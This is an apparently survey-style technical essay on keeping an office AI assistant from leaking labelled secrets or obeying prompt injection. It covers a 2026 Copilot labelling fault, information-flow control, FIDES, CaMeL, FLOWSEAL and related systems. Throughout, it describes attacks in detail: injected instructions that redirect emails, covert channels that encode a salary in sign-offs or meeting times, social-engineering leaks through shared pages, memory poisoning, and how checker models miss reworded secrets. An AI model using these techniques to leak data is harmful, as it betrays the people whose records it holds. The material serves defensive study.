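Most of the manager's 1,000 files have no label, so the monitor needs a default for them. Refusing them would deny the assistant most of the folder, while allowing them would let every unlabelled secret through. The software can also miss the label on a labelled file. itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, explains that one Microsoft service fetched a file's label using the file's address in SharePoint or OneDrive, the company's online storage. Rules based on labels therefore didn't cover files saved on a laptop. Microsoft changed this by having the Office program pass on the label itself.

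The rules fail when the labels are wrong. According to the 1977 integrity report, its guarantee is true "only to the extent that integrity levels are properly assigned", and the same applies to secrecy. Software causes some wrong labels. 이경인 (May 2026) reported in *New Outlook + Copilot draft* that whether Outlook added the label "General Document" to an AI-drafted reply depended on how the user inserted the draft. This was one user's account, and colleagues in the same organisation didn't have the problem. People also apply restrictive labels too widely. An employee who faces blame for a leak but none for an unhelpful assistant has good reason to mark everything "confidential".

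A label that was right when someone applied it can become wrong, as when a company announces a merger it had kept secret. McLean (1987) argued that a security model that never let labels change would be too confining to use. But changing a label can leak information, even when the change makes a file more secret. Sandhu points out that if a program with access to secrets raises a file's label, less-cleared users can no longer see the file. A malicious program could signal to them by hiding some files and leaving others visible.

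Documents that mix sensitive and harmless material are probably the most common problem in an office. A 40-page project plan with one paragraph about salaries must carry the combined restrictions of everything in it, so the whole plan is labelled "confidential, HR" and the assistant loses access to 39 harmless pages. The firm can label each paragraph separately, but that requires many more decisions. It can also produce a redacted copy or replace names with codes such as "Employee12345". FINOS warns that sensitivity depends on context, since a customer's name is sensitive beside an account balance but harmless in a news article. A rule that hides names everywhere would make the assistant useless for much ordinary work.

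Finally, blocking a file's content may not hide its name. Microsoft says that when a label rule blocks an item, Copilot doesn't access its content, but the item still appears in the citations under the answer. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) had reported that users saw no trace of such documents. In a later test, described in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Copilot withheld a confidential email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" but told the user that it had found one. A visible name does more harm when it is itself revealing, as with "redundancies_sales_march.xlsx". The firm can give the name its own label, or use a SharePoint setting to hide entire sites from Copilot.

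### The Copilot fault of early 2026

A fault let Copilot summarise confidential emails even though the emails had the right labels and customers had written the right rules. Those rules were data loss prevention (DLP) policies, which restrict what software may do with sensitive data, and they required Copilot to exclude anything labelled confidential.

In advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February 2026 and quoted by Office 365 for IT Pros, Microsoft blamed the failure on a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders seemed unaffected. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports, citing Microsoft's alerts, that the company began deploying a patch that day, within three hours of logging the fault. A week later Microsoft dated the problem back to 21 January. Office 365 for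 IT Pros takes this as the date of the first customer reports, while The Stack says it is unclear whether it marks those reports or the update that broke the check. On 19 February the fix had still not reached all customers, so the fault lasted about four weeks for some of them.

The notice also appeared on a support site for National Health Service (NHS) staff in England. According to GMX, the NHS said that the emails stayed with their authors and that no patient information had been exposed.

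Microsoft's check on the assistant missed two folders, which breaks Anderson's rule that the monitor must run on every access. Microsoft told The Stack that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but this was true only of the controls on users. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that confidential messages do end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder seems an obvious way to have found the failure.

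### Somebody still has to read the files

Engineers can fix a missing check, but they can't write code that supplies a label nobody has assigned. In the 1977 integrity report, labels come from an "external assignment" made by people outside the computer system. FINOS asks firms to review and clean their data before any AI system takes it in, which requires somebody or something to read it. Even a search that respects every permission relies on an indexing program that has already processed the text of the files the search will withhold. A payroll officer, a keyword scanner or another model will have to open the unlabelled files in the manager's folder before they can be labelled.

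## Tracking information after it has been read

The manager may need the assistant to do a job that involves pay, such as checking whether the budget covers a new post. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, the manager would have to start the assistant at "confidential, HR", and it could not write to anyone with a lower clearance, even before it opened the salary spreadsheet. Information-flow control instead attaches labels to the data and updates them as the assistant works, so the restrictions begin only when it reads something secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of location data, which an agent could use but not send to an outside network unless it had been anonymised. The firm still has to label its files and trust the software that tracks the labels.

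### Noninterference

The strictest goal for such a system is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It means that changing the secrets changes nothing that someone without clearance can see. For example, two copies of the office might be identical except that the sales lead earns 92,000 in one and 68,000 in the other. If both assistants get the same request and someone without clearance can see any difference in what they do, the system violates noninterference.

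Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, compare possible states of an agent's data in this way. In simplified notation, d₁ and d₂ are two states of everything the agent's tools can reach, and d₁ ≈ d₂ means that they agree on every public item. If run(d) is the state after the agent has finished, noninterference requires, for every d₁ and d₂:

if d₁ ≈ d₂, then run(d₁) ≈ run(d₂)

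This assumes that the agent always does the same thing with the same data. The output of real models is usually partly random, so a practical test would have to compare probabilities.

Noninterference rules out leaks that no filter would catch. Suppose the assistant ends its emails to a recruiter with "Best wishes" when the sales lead earns more than 90,000 and with "Kind regards" otherwise. Either email looks harmless, but a recruiter who knows the code learns whether the salary is above 90,000.

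Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too strict for agents because, in practice, it would forbid any tool call that might write something public after any call that might have read something secret. They aim for a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which requires that the sequence of tool calls the agent actually made would have had the same public effects whatever the secrets were. It does not cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of that sequence. If the agent books a meeting room only when somebody's salary is above 90,000, a colleague who sees the booking learns something about that salary, even though the booking doesn't mention it. Explicit secrecy also does not cover timing or the size of network messages. Web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system for Android phones, make a similar compromise.

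### Following a salary record

Suppose the firm lets the assistant read salaries. The manager asks it to check that the pay for a new sales post fits the budget, and then to email a recruiter the interview time. The software keeps a label for the whole context and updates it at each step.

| Step | What happens | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager makes the request | public |
| 2 | The assistant reads a salary record labelled "confidential, HR" | confidential, HR |
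| 3 | The model writes an email to the recruiter | confidential, HR |
| 4 | The software compares the email's label with the recruiter's clearance, which is "public", and blocks the email | confidential, HR |

In step 2, the software takes the join of the two labels:

public ⊕ (confidential, {HR}) = (confidential, {HR})

The email then takes the label of everything that was in the context when the model wrote it. Step 4 doesn't require reading the email, so it doesn't matter whether the model quoted the salary or hinted at it in a way that a filter would miss.

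Integrity labels work in the same way. When the assistant reads a stranger's email, its context becomes untrusted, and the software can then block it from making a payment. Costa and colleagues use two rules. A tool call with serious consequences may go ahead only if both the decision to make it and its details came from trusted data. The assistant may send information out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second rule limits the damage from an injected instruction, though the instruction could still make the assistant send a file to someone who is allowed to have it.

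### Why the labels spread

The recruiter in the example never gets the interview time, because an email that says only "Thursday at two" has the same label as one that quotes the salary. Everything else the assistant writes gets that label too, until somebody clears its context.

The restrictions accumulate as the assistant reads more files. A label can also list the people who may read an item, and combined information is then open only to people on every list. If the assistant reads one document meant for the manager, the payroll officer and the finance director, and another meant for the manager, the finance director and the sales lead, it can write only to the manager and the finance director. After it reads more documents, it may be able to write only to the manager.

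In an ordinary program, an engineer can often see which inputs a result depends on. If a line of code adds a price to a tax, for example, the total doesn't depend on anybody's salary, so it needs no salary label. But any word a language model writes may depend on anything in its context, so the cautious choice is to give the output every label attached to that context.

There is a reason for this caution, even when the output is only "Thursday at two". An injected instruction could tell the model to propose an interview at 9.20 if the salary is 92,000 and at 6.80 if it is 68,000. 6.80 would look odd as a time, but an attacker could find a better code. Only the label would show that the interview time might depend on the salary.

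An email can get a looser label if the model writes it again with less in its context. Costa and colleagues describe earlier work by Siddiqui and others, which looks for the messages that influenced a response and then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new email could carry only the calendar's label because the salary record was not in the context when the model wrote it. However, the choice of which messages to keep may still depend on the secret.

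### FIDES

Costa's team at Microsoft built FIDES, a system designed to keep restricted data out of the context. When a tool returns an item that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the item in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Other results enter the context as usual.

The model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing the variable's contents. If the manager asks the assistant to forward the last three emails to the finance director, the model can fetch the emails into a variable and pass it to the mail tool. Any text a stranger wrote in those emails then reaches the finance director, but it can't influence the model's choice of recipient.

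Some tasks need the agent to know what a message says. For these, FIDES can use a quarantined model that answers in a fixed format. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar if any of the latest emails requests one:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES puts their contents in a variable.
2. The quarantined model reads them and answers whether there is a meeting request, yes or no.
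3. The main model looks at the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model copies the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The agent passes that variable to the calendar tool.

FIDES can record the format of an answer in its label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, a choice from a short list carries a little more, and free text can carry any amount. The firm could therefore let untrusted yes-or-no answers, but not untrusted free text, affect the calendar. The stranger still controls the details of the meeting. An injected instruction could likewise make the quarantined model return an empty summary of somebody's emails.

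The main model may also open a variable and read everything in it. The model's context then takes on the variable's label, and the usual restrictions apply.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Without label rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. With the rules, none succeeded against the ordinary agent or FIDES. The researchers left out a few cases that the benchmark counted as successes, including some in which an attack changed only the text of an answer. When they switched off the rules but kept the variables, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because nothing stopped the main model from opening a variable and following instructions it found there.

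FIDES mainly helps by letting the agent finish more work under the rules. This table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The rules cut the ordinary agent's average from about 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovers some of the loss, reaching 50%. Travel is an exception because the rules permit many of its tools even after the agent has read untrusted text, so the ordinary agent loses nothing and FIDES only adds complexity. More capable models handle the variables better. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks and led the ordinary agent by 16 points on average.

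Some of the remaining failures are intended results of the rules. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and a prompt injection relies on the same behavior.

The perfect security score depended on very good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real firm doesn't know where attackers will write, so it would have to distrust many more fields or risk missing one. The tests also provide more evidence about injection than about secrets, since FIDES hid only untrusted data in variables and protected secret data through the rules on sending.

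### Planning around the labels

The model in FIDES isn't given the rules, so it may break them needlessly. In the recruiter example, an agent given the rules could send the interview time before opening the salary record.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent that plans in this way and runs on top of FIDES. The model receives the label of its context and the rule for each tool. Before it opens a variable, it must explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it expects to make next. It can also ask the user to vouch for untrusted text. If a colleague's email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions.

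The researchers measured how often an agent needs a person's approval. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and it reduced the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The researchers counted approvals only for tasks that the agent finished, and they assumed that the user would approve every request. Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks in which the right steps never depend on what the agent reads.

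An agent's memory creates a further problem because it can carry a secret or an injected instruction into a later request. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If an attacker put a false account number in the invoice, the agent may carry out the right steps and still pay the wrong person.

The SPA system has the model write a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. Software then traces the labels through the plan, including its branches, so an action that happens only if a salary is above 90,000 takes the salary's label even if the action contains no figure. Such an action can reveal something about the salary, and FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover this kind of leak. If the plan breaks a rule, the request fails and the model can't try again, because it could otherwise keep changing the plan until a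 version passed.

SPA saves each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of the result. The office assistant's note that the sales lead earns 92,000 would keep its "confidential, HR" label, so a month later the software would still block the assistant from sending an outsider an email that drew on the note.

Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo with tasks that run over several requests. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on this version and never on the original. But turning on the label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3% on the new version and from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original. Later requests retrieved saved results slightly less often with the checks on (89.9% of cases, compared with 95.4%), but most of the loss came from plans that used untrusted data in important actions. Paying even a genuine invoice requires such a plan, because the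 account number comes from outside the firm.

### Estimating how much an output depends on a secret

The labels would be less restrictive if software could tell that the interview time had nothing to do with the salary. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate this from inside the model.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. The method, also called GIF, makes small random changes U to the numbers for one passage, such as the salary record, and measures how far the probabilities for the next output token Y move. The quantity of interest is the mutual information I(U;Y), which is how much an observer who sees Y learns about U. It is zero if the changes make no difference to the output. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large model, so the researchers use an approximation:

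GIF = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + τλᵢ)

Here τ sets the size of the changes, and each λᵢ measures how strongly a change in one direction moves the output probabilities. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that I(U;Y) is at most GIF plus an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero.

In one example, a hiring agent has to reject candidates with less than five years' experience. One CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits to the hidden instruction, 27 to the hiring rules and 16 to the rest. In another example, an agent rewrites private notes as a public comment and leaves out a home address. GIF gives the address a score of zero, so the address would not be a reason to restrict the comment.

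The proof covers only tiny changes to the numbers that represent the actual text. Replacing 92,000 with 68,000 is a much larger change, so a low score doesn't establish noninterference. An attacker might also find a wording for which the approximation is poor.

Štorek and colleagues tested whether the score separates runs in which an agent broke a rule from runs in which it didn't. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With the 50 most influential tokens, the average result over six models was 0.91 and 0.92 on two sets of prompt injection tests, but only 0.75 on AgentDAM, which tests for privacy leaks. An older method based on the model's attention scores scored 0.57 on AgentDAM. The researchers told the software which tokens were secret or malicious, so these results measure only the tracking, not the labelling.

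The method needs access to a model's internal calculations, which customers of commercial models usually don't have. They may be able to use a smaller model's calculations instead. On AgentDojo, using a model with 0.6 billion weights to analyse the behaviour of much larger ones changed the detection scores by less than one percentage point.

### Talking an agent into a leak

An outsider may be able to get a secret out of an agent without injecting an instruction. Shim, Karim and colleagues devised three attacks that look like ordinary teamwork in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026). In their main example, Emily wants the mental health diagnosis of her ex-husband, Mark, which Jane's agent has.

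- Emily shares a page of notes on the case, with a blank section for Jane to fill in.
- Emily lists true and invented facts about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The facts that remain are the true ones.
- Emily asks for a one-word reply by email, while a shared page asks the agent to write out the details.

The researchers tried these on an agent with detailed instructions to get consent before sharing anything. It leaked 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the secret items respectively. The instructions applied when somebody requested information, but the agent often didn't recognise requests.

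The FLOWSEAL defence registers the protected records and their owners in advance. Software outside the model intercepts every message or edit that would leave the agent. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks those to known bad ones. FLOWSEAL assumes from the start that the agent has read every protected record, so its labels alone would block every message to anyone else. A second language model therefore decides whether to allow each of those messages.

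In FIDES, ordinary code checks each tool call against the rules, so Shim and colleagues are wrong to say that it leaves all enforcement to the language model. They didn't test FIDES against their attacks, so it is unclear how well it would have withstood them.

### Who decides what to release?

All these systems need some way to release information, or an assistant that had read one salary could never email a recruiter again. The designs differ in who or what decides. FIDES can apply a fixed rule, such as letting a yes-or-no answer through because it reveals little, although many such answers together can reveal more. Prudentia asks a person to approve the particular message. Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting users remove a confidentiality label altogether, because whether private information should be shared usually depends on the situation.

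FLOWSEAL's checker is a language model that receives the protected records and the proposed message, but not the conversation. It replies only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly replies "SAFE". The proof therefore leaves the checker with the hardest part of the problem, which is recognising derived information in a message.

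Štorek and colleagues also use a language model to decide whether to allow a proposed action. GIF picks out the one to three passages that most influenced the action, and the model bases its decision on those passages and the user's task. The researchers argue that a measure of influence isn't enough to make this decision, because the user may need the agent to use a secret.

This brings back the question of how to judge whether something is forbidden without seeing it. To find out whether an email reveals anyone's pay, the checker has to read the email and the pay records. The problem is smaller than before because the firm has already labelled the records and can clear the checker to read them. The checker also only has to compare one message with known records, which is easier than sorting 1,000 unknown files. But it can still make mistakes, and an attacker may have influenced the message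 it reads. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from the attacks they consider, so their results don't show what happens when a message contains instructions aimed at the checker.

They did measure what happens without the checker. The leaks in this table are from the shared-page attack, and the ordinary tasks are requests that need no secrets:

| Messages to unknown recipients | Secret items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
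|---|---|---|
| The checker decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| The software blocks all of them | 1.3% | 0% |
| The software allows all of them | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Compared with allowing everything, the checker prevented about 98% of the leaks, but the share of ordinary work that got done fell by seven percentage points. The 1.3% in the middle row can't come from the checker's mistakes, so differences of about a percentage point probably mean little.

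FLOWSEAL leaked more under other attacks, including 2.3% of the items when the attacker asked the agent to delete false entries, 2.2% when the attacker split the request between email and a shared page, and 3.3% on ConVerse, an existing set of conversations designed to extract private information. These rates are for the whole system. The checker's own error rate could be higher, because the agent sometimes refuses to share a secret before the checker has to decide. In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked 34.7% of the items with an earlier defence that only advised the agent, and none with FLOWSEAL.

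With GIF, a language model reads only the most influential passages instead of the full record of what the agent did. Its detection score was between 0.97 and 1.22 times what the same model scored with the full record. Weaker models improved most, probably because they would otherwise miss the important lines among thousands of harmless ones. With one passage per action, the model used about a third as many tokens on the two injection benchmarks. On the privacy benchmark, it used only about a fifth fewer.

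Shim and colleagues make a reasonable case for using a model to check outgoing messages. Code runs the check on every message to an unknown recipient, so an attacker can't avoid it by disguising a request as teamwork. The checker answers a narrow question and doesn't receive the attacker's stories about emergencies or consent. It does receive the protected records, so it can detect a paraphrase that a search for names and numbers would miss. The cost and delay were modest in their tests, at less than two cents per run and 37% more time than an agent with no defence. These are strong reasons to separate the checker from the agent, but they don't make the checker's answers reliable.

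In one of the researchers' own examples, the checker is inconsistent. The agent rewrote some protected information in vaguer terms and submitted it for checking, and the checker answered "SAFE". When the agent then tried to put the text on the shared page, the same kind of check blocked it. The researchers correctly describe this as one layer catching another's mistake, but both layers use the same checker.

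FLOWSEAL also withholds information that it should share. In another test, the records' owner had instructions to consent whenever the agent asked. The agent with FLOWSEAL shared the records in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 87% for agents with other defences, mainly because it asked for consent less often. The researchers report that the checker sometimes blocks a harmless message because it mentions a protected record by name, and sometimes misses a secret that the agent has reworded or buried in a longer sentence. An attacker might get a secret out in several pieces, each too small to look suspicious, but the researchers didn't test this.

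In one ConVerse conversation, FLOWSEAL released a detail about somebody's health because nobody had registered it as protected. The checker compares messages only with the records it receives, and it had received no record of this detail.

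## Giving the reading to a separate model

With FLOWSEAL, the agent reads the secrets and a second model checks what the agent sends. Researchers studying prompt injection have proposed the opposite, where a second model reads the risky material and the agent never sees it. The erased copy that answered "Does this reveal anyone's pay?" worked this way, and so does the quarantined model in FIDES.

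### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed building an assistant from two language models and a piece of ordinary software. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The software, called the controller, runs the tools and carries material between the models. Suppose the manager asks for a summary of the latest email:

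1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the email as $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the manager.

An instruction hidden in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which can't act on it. The summary could repeat the instruction, so the controller must never show the summary to the privileged model. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it on.

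Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if one programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker could also use the summary to trick the manager directly, for instance into pasting private text into a website.

### CaMeL on one task

The pattern has another weakness. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a plan without reading the notes, and the quarantined model then finds the address in them. A hostile line in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, so the assistant sends the attacker the document even though it follows its plan exactly.

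Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this flaw in 2025 and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the system with a simpler example, in which a user asks it to find Bob's address in their last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python before anything opens the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from.

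| Step in the program | Where the values come from |
|---|---|
| Fetch the last email | An outside sender, so the email is untrusted |
| Have the quarantined model find Bob's address | The email, so the address is untrusted too |
| Send the reminder to that address | The wording comes from the user's request and the recipient from the email |

Before the last step, the interpreter checks a policy that allows mail only to trusted recipients. If the user's policies list the address as trusted, the interpreter sends the reminder. If not, it can ask the user for approval. An injected instruction can change the address but can't add a step to the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, also notes that an injection reaching the quarantined model can only change a variable's value.

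CaMeL's tags can also record who may read a value, so the same check can protect secrets, as in FIDES. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL in a small programming language with a proof of noninterference. It mentions a mail rule that lets messages labeled secret go only to recipients on an approved list.

Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the firm's own computers. The company that supplies the privileged model would then see the manager's requests but not the files. The firm would still have to authorize the quarantined model to read everything, so that model would be the last in the chain of screeners.

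Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. They also warn that people who get too many approval requests may start approving all of them.

### What the separation costs

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, on the 21 Slack tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. They used four recent models, and the table gives the range of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

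| | CaMeL | ELBA |
|---|---|---|
| Without data policies | 13–17 | 14–18 |
| With data policies | 4–6 | 8–10 |

With the policies on, CaMeL completed 9 to 12 fewer of the 21 tasks, depending on the model. The comparison between the systems is rough because there were so few tasks, but ELBA still did better under attack. With policies on, it completed 40 to 52 of 105 attacked tasks, while CaMeL completed 22 to 30.

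Both systems resisted every attack in this comparison, even without policies. This is weak evidence for the separation, because recent models often resist the benchmark's attacks unaided. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases against teams of agents, and GPT-5.5 resisted them all with no added defence. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against the older GPT-4.1, and CaMeL cut this to 0.5%.

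CaMeL can't do some tasks because its planner must finish writing the program before it sees any data. For example, CaMeL can't carry out a request to do whatever a colleague's email asks. The planner also has to write code that handles the output of tools it has never seen in use. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL performed reasonably.

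Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons of this kind are unfair to the defences because they usually compare a defended agent working alone with an undefended agent that has unlimited human approvals. In their AgentDojo tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without human approval, while FIDES completed 50.1%. A firm that would otherwise make its staff approve every outgoing email may therefore get more work out of an agent with strict rules.

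### The pattern as a special case of label rules

ELBA takes its rules from programming languages. The agent acts by writing programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it can have. Software checks the type before the program runs. If a calculator agent is supposed to return a whole number, the software rejects a program that also deletes files, because the program's type shows that it does more than calculate.

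For secrets and untrusted text, Zhou and colleagues reuse a Haskell library called LIO. It keeps a current label for each computation, much as FIDES does for an agent's context. Its toLabeled function runs a piece of work separately, so the label rises only inside that work. The result comes back in a sealed wrapper that works like a variable in FIDES.

When the separate piece of work is a call to another model, toLabeled produces the dual-model pattern. The outer agent is the privileged model, the inner one is the quarantined model, and the sealed result serves as $VAR1. The inner model can have tools, because LIO checks each call against the current label. If it has read a stranger's web page, it could use a tool that accepts untrusted input, but it couldn't change something that only trusted data may affect. Willison's complete ban on tools is a stricter version of this rule.

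An ELBA agent can also look at a result and then write another program, which helps it finish more tasks than CaMeL. It takes about three times as long because of the extra calls to the model.

Zhou and colleagues also tested ELBA against a worst case, altering it so that any sub-agent that received an injected instruction got only that instruction as its prompt. All 735 attacks failed for each of the four models with policies on, while between 16% and 42% succeeded with policies off. This is better evidence than the ordinary benchmark because the result no longer depends on whether the model detects the attack. The agents again completed fewer tasks with policies on (40% to 48%) than with policies off (67% to 76%).

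### How much a restricted answer can carry

The firm can calculate the most that a quarantined model's answer could reveal. Let S be the secret and Y an answer chosen from k options. The information that Y carries about S is:

I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ k

H(Y) measures how uncertain the answer is before it arrives, and H(Y|S) measures how uncertain it is to someone who already knows the secret. An answer with k options is most uncertain when all k are equally likely, which gives log₂ k bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this limit to models whose replies must fit a fixed type. A series of n such answers has kⁿ possible combinations, so it carries at most n × log₂ k bits.

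| Answer | Number of options | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A date in the next 365 days | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| 100 characters of free text, using only small letters and spaces | 27¹⁰⁰ | 475 bits |

Two dates are just enough to encode any whole-number salary below 131,072, which takes 17 bits, because there are 365 × 365 = 133,225 possible pairs of dates. The short piece of free text could hold 27 salaries, and text with no length limit could hold the whole spreadsheet.

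The firm has to count every outcome that the recipient can tell apart. If the quarantined model can also fail to answer, a yes-or-no question has three possible outcomes, and the response can carry up to 1.6 bits. If the recipient can see how long the answer took, the delay may carry more information.

### Hostile text and secret text

The limit is most useful against hostile text. The word "yes" can't contain an instruction, so an attacker who controls the answer can only choose between actions already in the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It can still do harm if the choice is whether to pay an invoice.

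When the information is secret, the answer itself is a leak. A single bit may be the whole secret, such as whether the sales lead is on the redundancy list, and repeated questions can extract a longer secret. The limit restricts how much information gets out, which may have little to do with how much damage it does.

A quarantined model can leak secrets when it reads them together with hostile text. Dongol analyses a plan in which the model reads a user's private notes and a stranger's email, then drafts a reply that the plan sends to the stranger. An instruction in the email makes the model quote the notes in its reply. The model needs no tools to leak the notes, because the plan sends the reply.

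Labels stop this leak because the software treats any reply computed from the notes as private and refuses to send it, but this also blocks legitimate replies. Labels that follow only the data can still miss a leak through the agent's choices, as when the plan sends "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to catch this. When the reply doesn't need the notes, a simpler precaution is to give the quarantined model only the email.

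*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use secrets while revealing very little about them. A public agent, which has network access but can't see the secrets, draws up a list of options. A private agent, which can read the secrets but has no network connection, picks one.

This could solve the earlier problem of the recruiter who never got an interview time because the assistant had read a salary record. The public agent could collect eight times from the recruiter, and the private agent could choose one after reading whatever files it needed. Its choice would reveal at most three bits of information, even if it had read every salary in the firm. The public agent has to understand the options without the private agent's help, since any text the private agent adds could reveal more than three bits.

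Eisenach and colleagues also propose keeping running totals of how much secret data each agent has read and how much it has sent out since. The leak can't exceed the smaller total. An agent that has read 64 bytes of secrets and then sent two 50-byte messages can have leaked at most 64 bytes. The existing version of L3M does not keep these totals.

### Detectors that pass or block a document

When a quarantined model reads a document, the agent receives only the model's answer. A plain injection detector also reads the document and gives a one-bit answer, "pass" or "block", but after a "pass" the whole document enters the agent's context, so the one-bit limit doesn't restrict what the agent sees.

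The attacker's text may also mislead the detector. Determined attackers have defeated many published defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack, including twelve in one study that Dongol cites. A detector can still stop some crude attacks, but the firm shouldn't rely on it to protect the salary spreadsheet.

Some harmful text contains nothing a detector can recognize. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested Aegis, a memory system for agents made by the author's company. Aegis screens every memory before storing it. The screener caught 83% of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words.

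Karunanidhi then added 360 false statements to the memory, such as that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the true number was 20. They contained no instructions, and the screener refused none of them. The false statements made up only 1.2% of the stored material, but the share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi argues that a better detector would not help, because a false statement can look just like a true one and the screener would need outside information to tell them apart. The dual-model pattern doesn't solve this either, since the agent follows its plan correctly but uses false information. A screener for secrets can face the same difficulty, because the number 72,000 on its own could be a salary or the price of a van.

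Aegis has another defence that does not depend on the content. It ranks memories by how well they match the question and by how much it trusts the channel they came through. The default setting made no measurable difference (p = 0.80). A trusted channel could make up for a gap of at most 0.175 in the matching score, but the false memories gained 0.32 by being worded like the questions.

A stronger setting raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most of the untrusted material was harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, it kept all of them out of the search results, and accuracy fell to 4%. In the office, this setting could prevent the assistant from retrieving what customers had told it. Karunanidhi suggests reserving places in the results instead of lowering scores, but has not built this.

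### Compartments between agents

A firm can also divide the work among several complete agents. One might handle personnel files, another the mail, and a third might assign tasks to the other two. Each would have its own context and clearance, so the mail agent could not open the salary spreadsheet itself, even if an email contained an injected instruction to do so. But the agents still have to exchange messages, and protecting each one separately doesn't necessarily protect the group.

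Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants and asked a messaging agent to send a colleague a summary. The database contained an injected instruction, which the coordinator and the database agent correctly treated as data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

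The researchers prove that in any hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data affect an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that users can make fairly ordinary requests, such as asking to use one tool's result in the next step.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so that data has to go in the variables, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. The variables keep their labels when they pass between agents.

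| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, average of five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL for each agent | 0.2% |
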